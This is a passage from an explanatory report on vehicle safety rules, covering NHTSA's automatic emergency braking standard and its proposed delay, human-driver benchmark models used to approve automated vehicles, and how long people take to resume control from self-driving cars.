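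Standardizing the symbol is reasonable, since people borrow and rent unfamiliar cars, but NHTSA's choice of symbol is harder to defend. In a 2004 industry study that the agency cites, 45% of people showed high comprehension of the international standard symbol for a collision with a car ahead, compared with 23% for the SAE symbol that NHTSA chose. NHTSA preferred the SAE symbol because it shows no particular object and so can warn of pedestrians as well as cars. That argument would be stronger with evidence that drivers understand the symbol when a pedestrian is in front of them.

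NHTSA also decided not to require an alert that drivers can feel. Two industry commenters, the suppliers' group ASC and the parts maker ZF, cited research in which drivers reacted sooner to sound combined with touch than to sound combined with light. NHTSA said that supporters of such a requirement had supplied no data. But in its own balloon-car experiment, drivers braked sooner when a tug on the seat belt accompanied the beep, while adding a light made no significant difference. There are reasons to leave the choice to manufacturers, since a belt tug needs extra hardware and drivers may confuse a vibration with a lane-keeping alert. Still, the rule requires sound and light, which is not the combination that produced the quickest reactions.

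### Objections about low and high speeds

The parts maker Bosch argued that warnings are unnecessary below 30 km/h. At such speeds the last moment to steer comes before the last moment to brake, so the car can wait until the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle and still stop in time. The formulas in the previous section support this. Volkswagen added that mandatory warnings at low speed would cause many false alerts, especially about pedestrians, because the car would have to warn before it braked.

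NHTSA kept the requirement for warnings above 10 km/h, mainly to protect pedestrians, and noted that UN Regulation 152 uses the same threshold. It did not really answer Bosch's point about timing. If the car can still stop when braking starts 0.46 seconds before impact, a warning that gave the driver 1.5 seconds to react before then would have to come at a TTC of almost 2 seconds. At 30 km/h that is only 16 m away, a normal distance for a driver in town to start slowing down.

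The larger dispute was about high speeds. NHTSA had proposed that warnings and automatic braking should operate at any speed above 10 km/h, with no upper limit. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, objected that nobody could know what counted as compliance at speeds NHTSA did not test. Honda said long distances are difficult because a distant car covers fewer pixels in the camera image, errors in its estimated position grow, and the system may place it in the wrong lane. This could cause more false braking at the speeds where braking is most dangerous. Mitsubishi raised the danger to following vehicles.

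NHTSA made two concessions. The final rule caps the required speed range at 145 km/h for vehicles ahead, just above the highest US speed limit of 85 mph (137 km/h), and at 73 km/h for pedestrians. The agency also stressed that above the tested speeds, the system only has to work, not avoid a crash or slow the car by a given amount. It compared this requirement to the rule that every passenger car must have an inside mirror.

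The Federal Register notice uses a worked example to show that such a requirement was practical. To avoid a stopped vehicle from 80 km/h, a car that brakes at 0.7 g must start braking about 37 m away, at a TTC of 1.66 seconds. If the same car is travelling at 145 km/h and detects the vehicle only at 37 m, the TTC is 0.91 seconds and the car hits at 119 km/h. NHTSA estimates that this reduction in speed lowers the chance of a death from almost 20% to 6.8%. The driver would contribute nothing in this example, because most people could not reach the pedal before the impact.

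The calculation shows that a car's sensors need no more range than the tests already require, which answers the objection about sensor range. It does not settle the objection about false braking, which depends on how often the system misjudges what it detects at that range. NHTSA also listed six models with high maximum speeds according to their manuals, including 200 km/h for a Hyundai Palisade. Two of its examples, a Volvo S60 at 115 km/h and a Ford Bronco at 120 km/h, exceed the tested speeds but are below the 145 km/h the rule requires.

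To avoid contact at 80 km/h, a car that brakes at 0.7 g must take over from the driver 1.66 seconds before impact. The Japanese guideline in the previous section assumes that drivers may begin an ordinary lane change as late as 1.4 seconds before impact, so the car may brake before a driver who plans to change lanes has started to. A car that brakes harder, at 9 m/s², can wait until 1.23 seconds before impact, which removes the conflict with those lane changes but leaves less room for error.

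FMVSS 127 tests for false braking by having cars drive over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. A car fails if it brakes at least 0.25 g harder than the driver does. That limit is low enough to protect most following drivers. If a car brakes at 0.25 g for one second, a driver behind who takes 2 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of only about 4 m to avoid a collision. But the standard has only two false-braking tests, and a car that passes both may still brake for a shadow or a bridge.

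### The proposed delay to 2031

NHTSA first proposed to give manufacturers three years to comply with most of the rule, and four for pedestrian tests in the dark. The final rule, issued in May 2024, gave them until 1 September 2029 because the agency accepted that the technology needed more time. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and cost about $354 million a year, mostly for software. It expected about 5% of new vehicles to need an additional radar.

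After manufacturers asked for changes, NHTSA clarified the requirements for the warning's sound and symbol in November 2024 and corrected an error in a pedestrian test, but denied the other requests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation then asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. A freeze by the Trump administration added to the uncertainty, and Brown's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* describes carmakers as unsure when the rule would apply and in what form.

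On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking deadlines by two years. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* gives the proposed deadlines as 1 September 2031 for major carmakers and 1 September 2032 for small manufacturers and companies that complete or alter vehicles. Despite the title, the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, which has a 60-day public comment period. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and add a procedure for checking that the car detects its own faults.

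The agency's reason is that, in preliminary tests, model year 2025 vehicles had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The FMVSS 127 tests with a vehicle ahead take place in daylight, so any problem with darkness concerns the pedestrian tests. That weakness is serious because 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

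Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of safety, medical and insurance organizations, notes that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking and that manufacturers had more than five years to prepare. It also finds the decision hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to introduce automated vehicles sooner, since they rely on automatic braking.

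The 90% figure is weak evidence that new vehicles can avoid contact at 80 km/h without the driver's help. It reflects a voluntary commitment by manufacturers to fit low-speed systems, and in the Federal Register notice NHTSA put the share of new vehicles that met even the existing NCAP braking tests at about 65%.

In 2024 NHTSA argued that many cars from model years 2019 and 2020 had repeatedly avoided the target at speeds above those in its existing tests, and concluded that higher requirements were practicable. Its announcement of the delay gives no failure rates for the 2025 models, so it is hard to tell whether most cars fall far short or a few fail occasionally. A delay avoids forcing unreliable braking onto the road if most fall far short, but if only a few fail occasionally, manufacturers might be able to fix the remaining faults by 2029.

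Based on the 2024 estimate, if no car met the standard before its deadline, a two-year delay would forgo the benefit of two years' new vehicles, or roughly 720 lives saved. The real number should be lower, because NHTSA expected many models to comply early as manufacturers redesigned them. The agency would have to weigh those lives against any deaths and injuries from false braking, and it has asked the public for data on that risk.

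## Using a human driver as the standard for automated vehicles

Rules for automated driving use two response times that are easy to confuse, which are how quickly the automated car starts to brake and how quickly a human driver would have braked in the same situation. Regulators use the human response time to decide which crashes the car should have been able to prevent. Suppose another car swerves in just ahead of an automated car and they collide. Even if the automated car braked within 0.3 seconds, it may have failed to meet the standard if a careful driver would have slowed down when the other car began to drift. If no human driver could have avoided the crash, a regulator may excuse it, even though a faster machine might have stopped.

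### Response times in the rules

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains both kinds of figure. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's input, at up to 130 km/h, on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists. When a slower car cuts in at a steady speed, the automated car must avoid a collision if

TTC > Δv/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where Δv is the closing speed in m/s. The first term is the TTC needed to slow to the other car's speed at 6 m/s². The 0.35 seconds presumably covers the system's response and the delay in the brakes. The TTC counts from when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking, and the rule applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then. At a closing speed of 10 m/s the limit is 1.18 seconds, or about 12 m.

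The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers driverless vehicles, has a similar rule. It allows 0.1 seconds to start braking and another 0.3 seconds to reach full braking. These figures leave out most of the sensing delay, because the car can use the 0.72 seconds of visible movement to recognize the cut-in. For a vehicle with standing passengers, the rule assumes braking at only 2.4 m/s², which raises the limit at a closing speed of 60 km/h from 1.64 to 3.63 seconds.

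Both regulations also assume reaction times for people, including the drivers around the automated car.

| Rule | Whose response | Time before braking | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN 157, cut-in | Automated car | 0.35 s, probably including brake delay | 6 m/s² |
| EU 2022/1426, cut-in | Automated car | 0.1 s | 6 m/s² |
| UN 157, first driver model | Benchmark human | 1.15 s | 7.6 m/s² |
| UN 157, second driver model | Benchmark human | 0.75 s | up to 6 m/s² |
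| UN 157, lane change by the automated car | Driver coming up behind | 1.4 s, or 0.4 s after a second of visible sideways movement | 3 m/s² |
| EU 2022/1426, turning across traffic | Driver with right of way | 1.5 s | 3 m/s² |

The requirements in the last two rows prevent an automated car from relying on other people to react quickly. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 3 m/s², as the rule assumes, needs 53 m to stop, which corresponds to a TTC of 3.8 seconds. If an automated car turns across the road at a shorter TTC, the approaching driver has to react faster or brake harder than this to stop in time.

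### A driver who waits for a threshold

Regulation 157 requires the system to avoid causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To separate preventable situations from unpreventable ones, it provides two models of a human driver as benchmarks. A tester runs a model through a simulated situation, and if the model avoids the crash, the automated car should too. The models are guidance, and under the regulation, automated cars should also avoid some crashes that the models cannot.

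"Performance model 1" works with fixed thresholds. For a cut-in, it goes through these steps:

1. The other car may wander up to 0.375 m either side of the centre of its lane without any response.
2. Once it goes further, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking can start.
4. The driver brakes only if TTC is below 2 seconds.
5. Deceleration builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) and stays there.

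The model never steers. If the car ahead brakes suddenly, the same 1.15 seconds start when its deceleration exceeds 5 m/s². If the car ahead pulls out of the lane and reveals a stopped vehicle, the 1.15 seconds start when that car leaves its 0.375 m zone.

A delay of 1.15 seconds is close to the average for drivers who met the foam block, so it represents an attentive driver with ordinary reactions. The weakness is the point from which the delay is measured. The next table assumes lanes 3.5 m wide and cars 1.8 m wide, each starting in the middle of its lane, with TTC already below 2 seconds.

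| Sideways speed of the other car | First movement to braking | Its near side when braking starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 2.4 s | 0.13 m short of the lane marking |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.9 s | 0.10 m over |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.5 s | 0.68 m over |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.4 s | 1.25 m over |

A real driver would respond sooner to a car that swerves than to one that drifts. In the threshold model, the simulated driver responds sooner to the swerving car only because it crosses the first 0.375 m in less time. At 1.5 m/s, the other car is already 0.4 m into the simulated driver's path when braking starts.

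The model and the cut-in rule for the automated car also differ on which crashes should be avoided. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold model avoids the crash if the other car is at least 21 m ahead when it leaves its zone. If nobody brakes, that gap shrinks to about 13 m by the time the tyre is 0.3 m over the marking in a lane change at 1 m/s, and to 5.5 m in one at 0.5 m/s. The cut-in rule requires avoidance from 12 m upwards in both cases. It is therefore slightly stricter than the human benchmark for the faster lane change and much more lenient for the slower one, where the simulated driver has started to brake before TTC is measured under the rule.

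### A driver who anticipates

"Performance model 2", the fuzzy safety model, starts braking gently when a situation might become dangerous and brakes harder as the danger grows. Fuzzy logic replaces a yes-or-no threshold with a degree between 0 and 1.

The model first checks sideways movement. If the other car is ahead, slower and moving towards the simulated driver's car, the model compares two times: how long the other car would take to close the sideways gap, and how long the driver's car would take to pass it completely. There is a risk if

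side gap / sideways speed < (gap ahead + both car lengths) / closing speed + 0.1 s

It then checks the gap ahead in two ways. The proactive check asks whether the driver could stop safely if the other car braked at 7 m/s². It is 0 if braking at a comfortable 4 m/s² would be enough, 1 if even 6 m/s² would not, and in between it changes in a straight line. The critical check assumes that the other car keeps its speed, and it rises from 0 to 1 in the same way. The resulting deceleration is

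b = 4 × proactive value, if the critical value is 0

b = 4 + (6 − 4) × critical value, otherwise

with both in m/s². Braking begins 0.75 seconds after the check detects the risk.

When a driver is travelling at 25 m/s and a car cuts in at 15 m/s, the proactive check rises above 0 when the gap shrinks to 85 m and reaches 1 at 57 m. At 70 m, the model brakes at about 2.1 m/s². The critical check rises above 0 at 20 m and reaches 1 at 16 m. The threshold model would not brake until 20 m, where TTC falls below 2 seconds.

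The model's strength and its main fault both come from the sideways check. At a gap of 70 m, with cars 4.5 m long, the driver would need 7.9 seconds to pass, so the model counts any movement that would close the sideways gap within 8 seconds. If that gap is 1.7 m, a drift of 0.21 m/s is enough, and a car may drift that fast while wandering within its lane.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a different approach in 2017. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) defines the gap at which a following car can always avoid hitting the one ahead, provided that both stay within stated limits:

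d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during the response time and must then brake at b or more, while the front car may brake at up to B. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. This is the warning-distance formula for a braking leader, except that it allows for the rear car still speeding up when the danger begins.

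A longer response time therefore increases the safe gap both by adding to the distance covered before braking and by raising the speed from which the rear car has to brake. With both cars at 25 m/s, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s² (values chosen for illustration), the safe gap is 58 m for a response time of 0.5 seconds, 78 m for 1 second and 120 m for 2 seconds. Going from 1 to 2 seconds adds 42 m, more than the 25 m the car travels in a second at its starting speed.

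With the machine's response time, the RSS formula gives the following distance an automated car should keep, and with a human's response time it can also serve as a benchmark for what a person could have prevented. The benchmark is less convincing with these values, because a two-second response time gives a headway of nearly five seconds, far more than the two seconds that most US driving authorities advise. For an automated car with a response time of 0.5 seconds, the formula gives a distance of 30 m at 60 km/h, close to the 26.7 m that Regulation 157 requires at that speed.

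*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) compares RSS with the two models then in Regulation 157 and with the fuzzy safety model, which the researchers designed themselves. In the first three, the driver either does nothing or brakes fully. The comparison showed that anticipation greatly reduces the number of unpreventable situations, because a driver who has already slowed a little often avoids the emergency. When the researchers checked the models against real traffic, the fuzzy safety model classified situations best, so it went into the proposal to amend the regulation.

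Drones recorded that traffic over German motorways on ordinary days. Such data can show whether a model brakes when people do not, and the fuzzy safety model did badly on this because it often braked for cars that never crossed the lane marking. The data reveal much less about emergencies, which are the only situations where a regulator needs to ask what was preventable.

### The UN models in 38 near-crashes

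In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (2025), Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman tested both current UN models on 38 near-crashes. In each one, a slower car changed lanes abruptly in front of a driver, who braked and avoided a collision. The near-crashes came from SHRP2, the US project that also supplied most of the recordings for Markkula's 2016 study of braking in real crashes.

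The researchers reconstructed each event from video by drawing a box around the other car and interpolating between frames, and corrected the distances with radar where they could. They then removed the real driver's braking, so that the car kept a constant speed until the model being tested took over by braking. The other car always followed its original path. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision.

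| | Human drivers | Threshold model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with braking | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Collisions | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Braked before the other car reached the lane marking | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Median position of the other car at that moment | 0.23 m short of the marking | 0.24 m over | 0.30 m short |

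The threshold model braked later than the human in 27 of its 34 events. It never braked in four events, none of which ended in a collision. In three of those, the TTC was still above 2 seconds when the reaction time ended, and in the fourth the simulated car had already begun to pass. The three collisions all involved a car that moved sideways relatively fast, as expected from the calculation above.

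The fuzzy safety model braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, by more than 2 seconds in five of them. It once braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the threshold model is neither competent nor careful, and that the fuzzy safety model may be too careful.

The sample is small. Three collisions in the 24 events that needed a response is 12.5%, but a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 32% would be consistent with that result. It also has several biases:

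- Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, compared with a third of licensed US drivers. Younger drivers tend to detect hazards more slowly.
- SHRP2 found near-crashes mainly by looking for hard braking or swerving. Drivers who eased off early are missing, and so are those who never noticed the other car and were lucky.
- The researchers left out events in which the driver steered or distraction contributed, and others that looked harmless on video.
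- Every human in the sample avoided a collision, which looks like a serious bias in favour of people. It matters little, because only three of the 685 cut-ins that the researchers started from were crashes.

Olleja and colleagues think the drivers were probably average or slightly worse. If so, a benchmark based on a careful driver should have braked earlier than these drivers did, and the threshold model looks even worse.

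The way the researchers timed drivers' responses makes the threshold model's braking look later than it is. They counted a response from the moment the car was slowing at 0.2 m/s², which a driver can cause just by lifting a foot from the accelerator. Drivers usually need a few tenths of a second more to reach the brake, so part of the half-second difference may be time they spent coasting, which the model does not do. The timing method does not affect the three collisions.

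A benchmark that brakes too late classes some preventable crashes as unpreventable, so a regulator could approve an automated car that crashes where people would not. A benchmark that brakes too early may set a standard that no person could meet. For example, a car may drift slightly, steady for a second or two and then swerve into the lane. The fuzzy safety model may avoid a collision because it had already slowed at the first drift. A careful driver would have seen no reason to brake then, and could not avoid the collision.

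Olleja and colleagues want both models to account for urgency, for example through the other car's sideways speed or the time before it enters the driver's path. They also suggest using comfort-zone boundaries, the points at which people begin to feel unsafe, to keep a model from braking too soon. They argue that developers should test any such model on near-crashes and crashes as well as everyday traffic, and compare the timing of braking as well as the number of collisions. In a later thesis, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (2026), Olleja proposes defining the start of a lane change by combining a sideways-speed threshold with the existing position threshold.

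### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo built its own benchmark, called NIEON, which represents a non-impaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. It uses the surprise-based reaction times described earlier, which are longer when danger develops slowly. The UN models do not adjust reaction time for urgency.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs its system and a simulated human driver through the same scenarios, in which another road user creates the danger, and compares their collisions and injury-causing collisions. Waymo can make the test stricter or easier by changing the intercept of the reaction-time line, the part that does not depend on how the danger develops. The intercept was 0.63 seconds in the line fitted to 36 real events. Raising it to 0.83 seconds would make the simulated driver react 0.2 seconds later in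 every scenario, much like choosing a slower percentile of the population.

Waymo uses a larger intercept for conflicts with vehicles than for those with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, so it compares its cars with a simulated human who reacts faster when a vulnerable road user is at risk. That priority is sensible, and Waymo sets the values according to the level of risk it considers acceptable. But this means the company being tested also decides how fast the simulated human reacts.

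In 2022 Waymo reported results from simulations of fatal crashes in Arizona, in which the simulated car replaced the vehicle that had to respond to someone else's action. NIEON, the model of a sober, attentive human driver, prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's system prevented 75% and reduced the estimated risk by 93%. Most of the benefit in these crashes would therefore have come from sobriety and attention alone, with a smaller additional improvement from the automated system.

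The newest version of the benchmark is the Reference Driver, the active-inference model described earlier. It would be awkward to write into a public regulation because four of its developers worked for Waymo, and Schumann and colleagues disclose that two US patent applications may cover techniques in their paper. By contrast, anyone can download the code for the fuzzy safety model.

### Should a machine have to do better than a careful person?

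An attentive human is already a demanding standard. Real drivers are sometimes drunk, asleep or looking at a phone, so a car that always matched a careful driver would avoid many of their crashes. Regulators who required better performance than that might keep such cars off the road for years while people went on crashing. Olleja's thesis describes the usual aim as a positive risk balance, meaning that automated driving reduces overall harm or at least does not increase it. The average driver may not be a good enough benchmark for this, so researchers and regulators prefer an attentive, skilled or careful one.

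The objection to this standard is that much of human reaction time comes from limits a machine does not share, such as having to look up or move a foot. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap closes by about 14.5 m during the threshold model's reaction and brake delay, while the cut-in rule allows the automated car 3.5 m. A car judged only against the human could lose the other 11 m to delay and still pass. Regulation 157 does not permit this, at least in principle, because it also requires the car to avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely without causing another.

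The EU sets a stricter standard at low speeds. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires cars that park themselves, at no more than 30 km/h, to avoid every collision with anyone or anything in their path ahead, whatever the TTC. With the response and braking times in the earlier EU rule, a car needs about 8 m to stop from 30 km/h and 1.3 m from 10 km/h. A manufacturer can therefore meet the stricter rule by making the car drive slowly wherever someone might step out. This would not work on a motorway, where a car that slowed for every vehicle that might cut in would obstruct traffic and endanger the drivers behind it.

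A stricter reaction time also does not address an automated system's most worrying weakness, which is failing to recognize or anticipate a hazard. Both UN models and NIEON represent a driver who recognizes what is happening. An automated system may classify the side of a lorry as open sky, or fail to predict that a child will follow a ball. Its short response time does not help in these cases because it never starts to respond. The comparison will miss such errors if the simulation gives the system the correct position of every object.

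Failures are harder to investigate in newer automated driving systems, where a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Japan told a UN working group in October 2026 that these systems respond flexibly to traffic, but that their reasoning is difficult to see and their failures are difficult to reproduce, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which publishes summaries of the group's documents.

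Crash rates reflect misreadings, whatever caused them. The EU's 2022 regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation for a new system. But showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take about 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years of continuous driving by 1,000 cars. Nobody can collect that evidence before the first cars go on sale, so regulators need benchmark models to judge responses in advance and monitoring to find misreadings afterwards.

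It is reasonable to expect an automated vehicle to do at least as well as a careful human driver in each situation, and possibly better. Where engineers know how fast a machine can respond and brake, as when another vehicle cuts in, a rule can specify that performance directly, without simulating a human driver. The human benchmark is most useful for judging whether a good driver would have anticipated trouble, but anticipation is the part of human driving that the current UN models represent worst.

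### The rules adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale under a UN agreement, and Global Technical Regulation 26, which other countries, such as Canada, must write into their own law. A summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, says they cover Levels 3 to 5 and do not allow systems that keep learning as they drive.

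Regulators still use a human driver as the standard for automated vehicles. UN News (2026) reports that an automated system must match or exceed a competent human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the draft that the responsible working party approved in January requires systems to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver".

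The way a manufacturer proves that a vehicle meets the standard has changed. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) record Japan's representative explaining that the rules rely less on fixed tests with pass-or-fail limits than on an audit of how the company manages safety, a safety case (a structured argument with evidence), and the company's reports on how its vehicles perform in use. This approach suits systems that will meet far more situations than anyone can list, and it can cover misread situations as well as slow responses.

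It also does not define the careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarizes guidance the UK proposed in May 2026, under which each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the standard, taking account of national differences. The proposal accepts both reference-driver models and approaches based on the vehicle's behaviour. Under this guidance, one company could measure its cars against a driver who brakes after 1.15 seconds and another against one who anticipates, and both could claim to meet the same standard. Authorities would have to judge the benchmark as well as the car, since the 38 near-crashes show how much two official versions of a careful driver can differ.

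The EU's 2022 regulation similarly lets manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, taking into account crash data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the technology. The regulation also keeps the fixed cut-in formula, and a manufacturer that departs from it has to justify its assumptions and support them with data from vehicles in use.

Work on the UN rules continues. In October 2026 the European Commission presented metrics that could detect risky driving before it leads to a crash, tested on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead identified the crash 88% of the time, and time to collision (TTC) 83%. These metrics measure how close a car came to danger without needing a model of a human driver, but they don't show whether a careful person would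 have stayed further away.

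## When a person must take back control

The drivers in the braking experiments already had their hands on the wheel, a foot near the brake and a rough idea of the traffic around them. A person whose car has been driving itself may have none of these. A two-second allowance does not include the time that person needs to get back into position and take in the traffic.

### What the person has to do first

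Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h) while the person in the driver's seat reads on a tablet. When a tone sounds, the person has to stop reading, put the tablet down and look up, then work out which lane the car is in, what the vehicles around it are doing and why the car cannot continue. They also have to put their hands and feet back on the controls. After that, they still have to decide whether to brake, steer or carry on, and then do it.

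Some of these steps overlap, since people can reach for the wheel while they look around. But the physical part takes much longer than an ordinary foot transfer. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) reports that moving the arms from another task to the controls takes longer than perceiving and understanding the request, especially when the arms have far to go.

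### Takeover times in experiments

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of 4,556 participants, whose hands and feet were off the controls before they took over. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Nearly all came from simulators, and only five studies used real cars.

The researchers also fitted a model that estimates the effect of each condition while holding the others constant. Its baseline is a person in a Level 3 car doing a visual task with nothing in their hands. They hear a request to take back control in an urgent situation, usually with a collision no more than 8 seconds away, and there is no other traffic.

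| Change from the baseline | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| Vibration as well as sound | 1.80 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Other traffic to consider | 2.58 s |
| No sound with the request | 2.66 s |
| Device held in the hands | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

The model works with logarithms, so the effects multiply. For a person holding a tablet in traffic, with no urgency, it gives

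2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 × 1.59 ≈ 5.2 s

People also respond faster with practice. They took over about a second faster on their second takeover in an experiment than on their first. Most of the studies tested each person more than once, so an owner who has not had a takeover request for weeks may be slower than these averages. The averages are also too low because they leave out people who never responded.

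In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers took to resume control without time pressure. In a simulator, 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the car, then took over when prompted, as they might before leaving a motorway. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph (113 km/h), according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*.

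Takeover times recorded in real cars can be much shorter. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and calculated a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Manufacturers' test drivers are generally trained to watch the road, which probably explains much of the difference. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a driver reading a newspaper would take over.

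As with braking, a few people need far longer than average to take back control. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues include, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, the 95th percentile would be about 7.8 seconds. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) advises designers to consider the whole range of times rather than just the average.

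At 30 m/s, the car covers these distances:

| Time | Where it comes from | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | usual allowance for a driver | 60 m |
| 2.72 s | mean of the averages in Zhang and colleagues | 82 m |
| 5.2 s | their model, with a handheld device, traffic and low urgency | 155 m |
| 7.8 s | estimated 95th percentile for older drivers who had been reading | 234 m |
| 19.8 s | slowest average in Zhang and colleagues | 594 m |
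| 25.7 s | slowest time in Eriksson and Stanton | 771 m |

A car that keeps driving competently until the person is ready may cover 771 m of motorway without incident, but even 60 m is too far if the car has already stopped steering.

### First touch and stable control

Researchers differ on when takeover time ends. Liang and colleagues describe two common endpoints. One is the first physical sign that the driver is returning to the controls, such as a hand on the wheel or a button press. The other is the first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

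The time a driver takes to first touch the controls is a poor measure of how hard a takeover is. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which people got ready to use the controls about equally fast in different situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* describes a simulator experiment with 30 people, whose takeover reaction time averaged 3.12 seconds. Neither the headway nor the acceleration of the car ahead significantly changed that time, but both changed the "takeover control time", which the researchers measured separately.

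A deliberate input does not show that the driver has stable control, because a 2-degree turn of the wheel could begin either a smooth lane change or a panicked swerve. A short takeover time can be a sign of danger. Zhang and colleagues note that in several studies, people who had little time responded quickly but hazardously, with severe braking or steering.

One experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues tested how much time people need between taking over and reaching the point the car cannot handle. Of the 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds tested, 4 was the shortest that kept collisions within the researchers' chosen limit. Adding 4 seconds to the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds gives about 6.7 seconds, in which a car moving at 30 m/s travels about 200 m. Someone who takes over more slowly than average would need more time.

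### How the time offered shapes the time taken

People who have longer to take over generally use some of the extra time. In an earlier review of 25 studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarize, Eriksson and Stanton found mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds when the car offered 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Over longer periods the effect levels off, as in a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues that Liang and colleagues include:

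| Time offered | Mean takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.9 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.0 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.5 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.9 s |

Zhang and colleagues explain this with Summala's distinction between how fast people can act and how fast they see a reason to act. When people have time to spare, they check their mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over.

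It is therefore circular to use drivers' average takeover time to decide how much time to give them. If an experiment gives drivers 7 seconds before a crash, no one can record a takeover time of 10 seconds. Drivers who need 10 seconds either rush or crash, and the published average may not include the crashes. Zhang and colleagues say that their results cannot show how much time is safe.

Researchers have nevertheless suggested figures. Many experiments use 7 seconds, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that people then have a poor awareness of the traffic around them. They propose adjusting the time to the person and the situation:

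time offered = predicted takeover time + buffer

Across the reviewed studies, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds. The buffer partly reflects which times the researchers tested, since an experiment comparing 4 and 7 seconds cannot show whether 9 would be better. Drivers may also dismiss a very early takeover request as a false alarm.

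An adaptive system would have to predict the takeover time from signals such as where the driver is looking and whether their hands are near the wheel. It could use the prediction when the need for a handover is foreseeable well in advance, as at a motorway exit. The prediction helps much less with an unexpected obstacle, because the car cannot issue a takeover request before its sensors detect the problem. To give the driver 8.65 seconds at 30 m/s, the sensors must detect the problem 260 m away.

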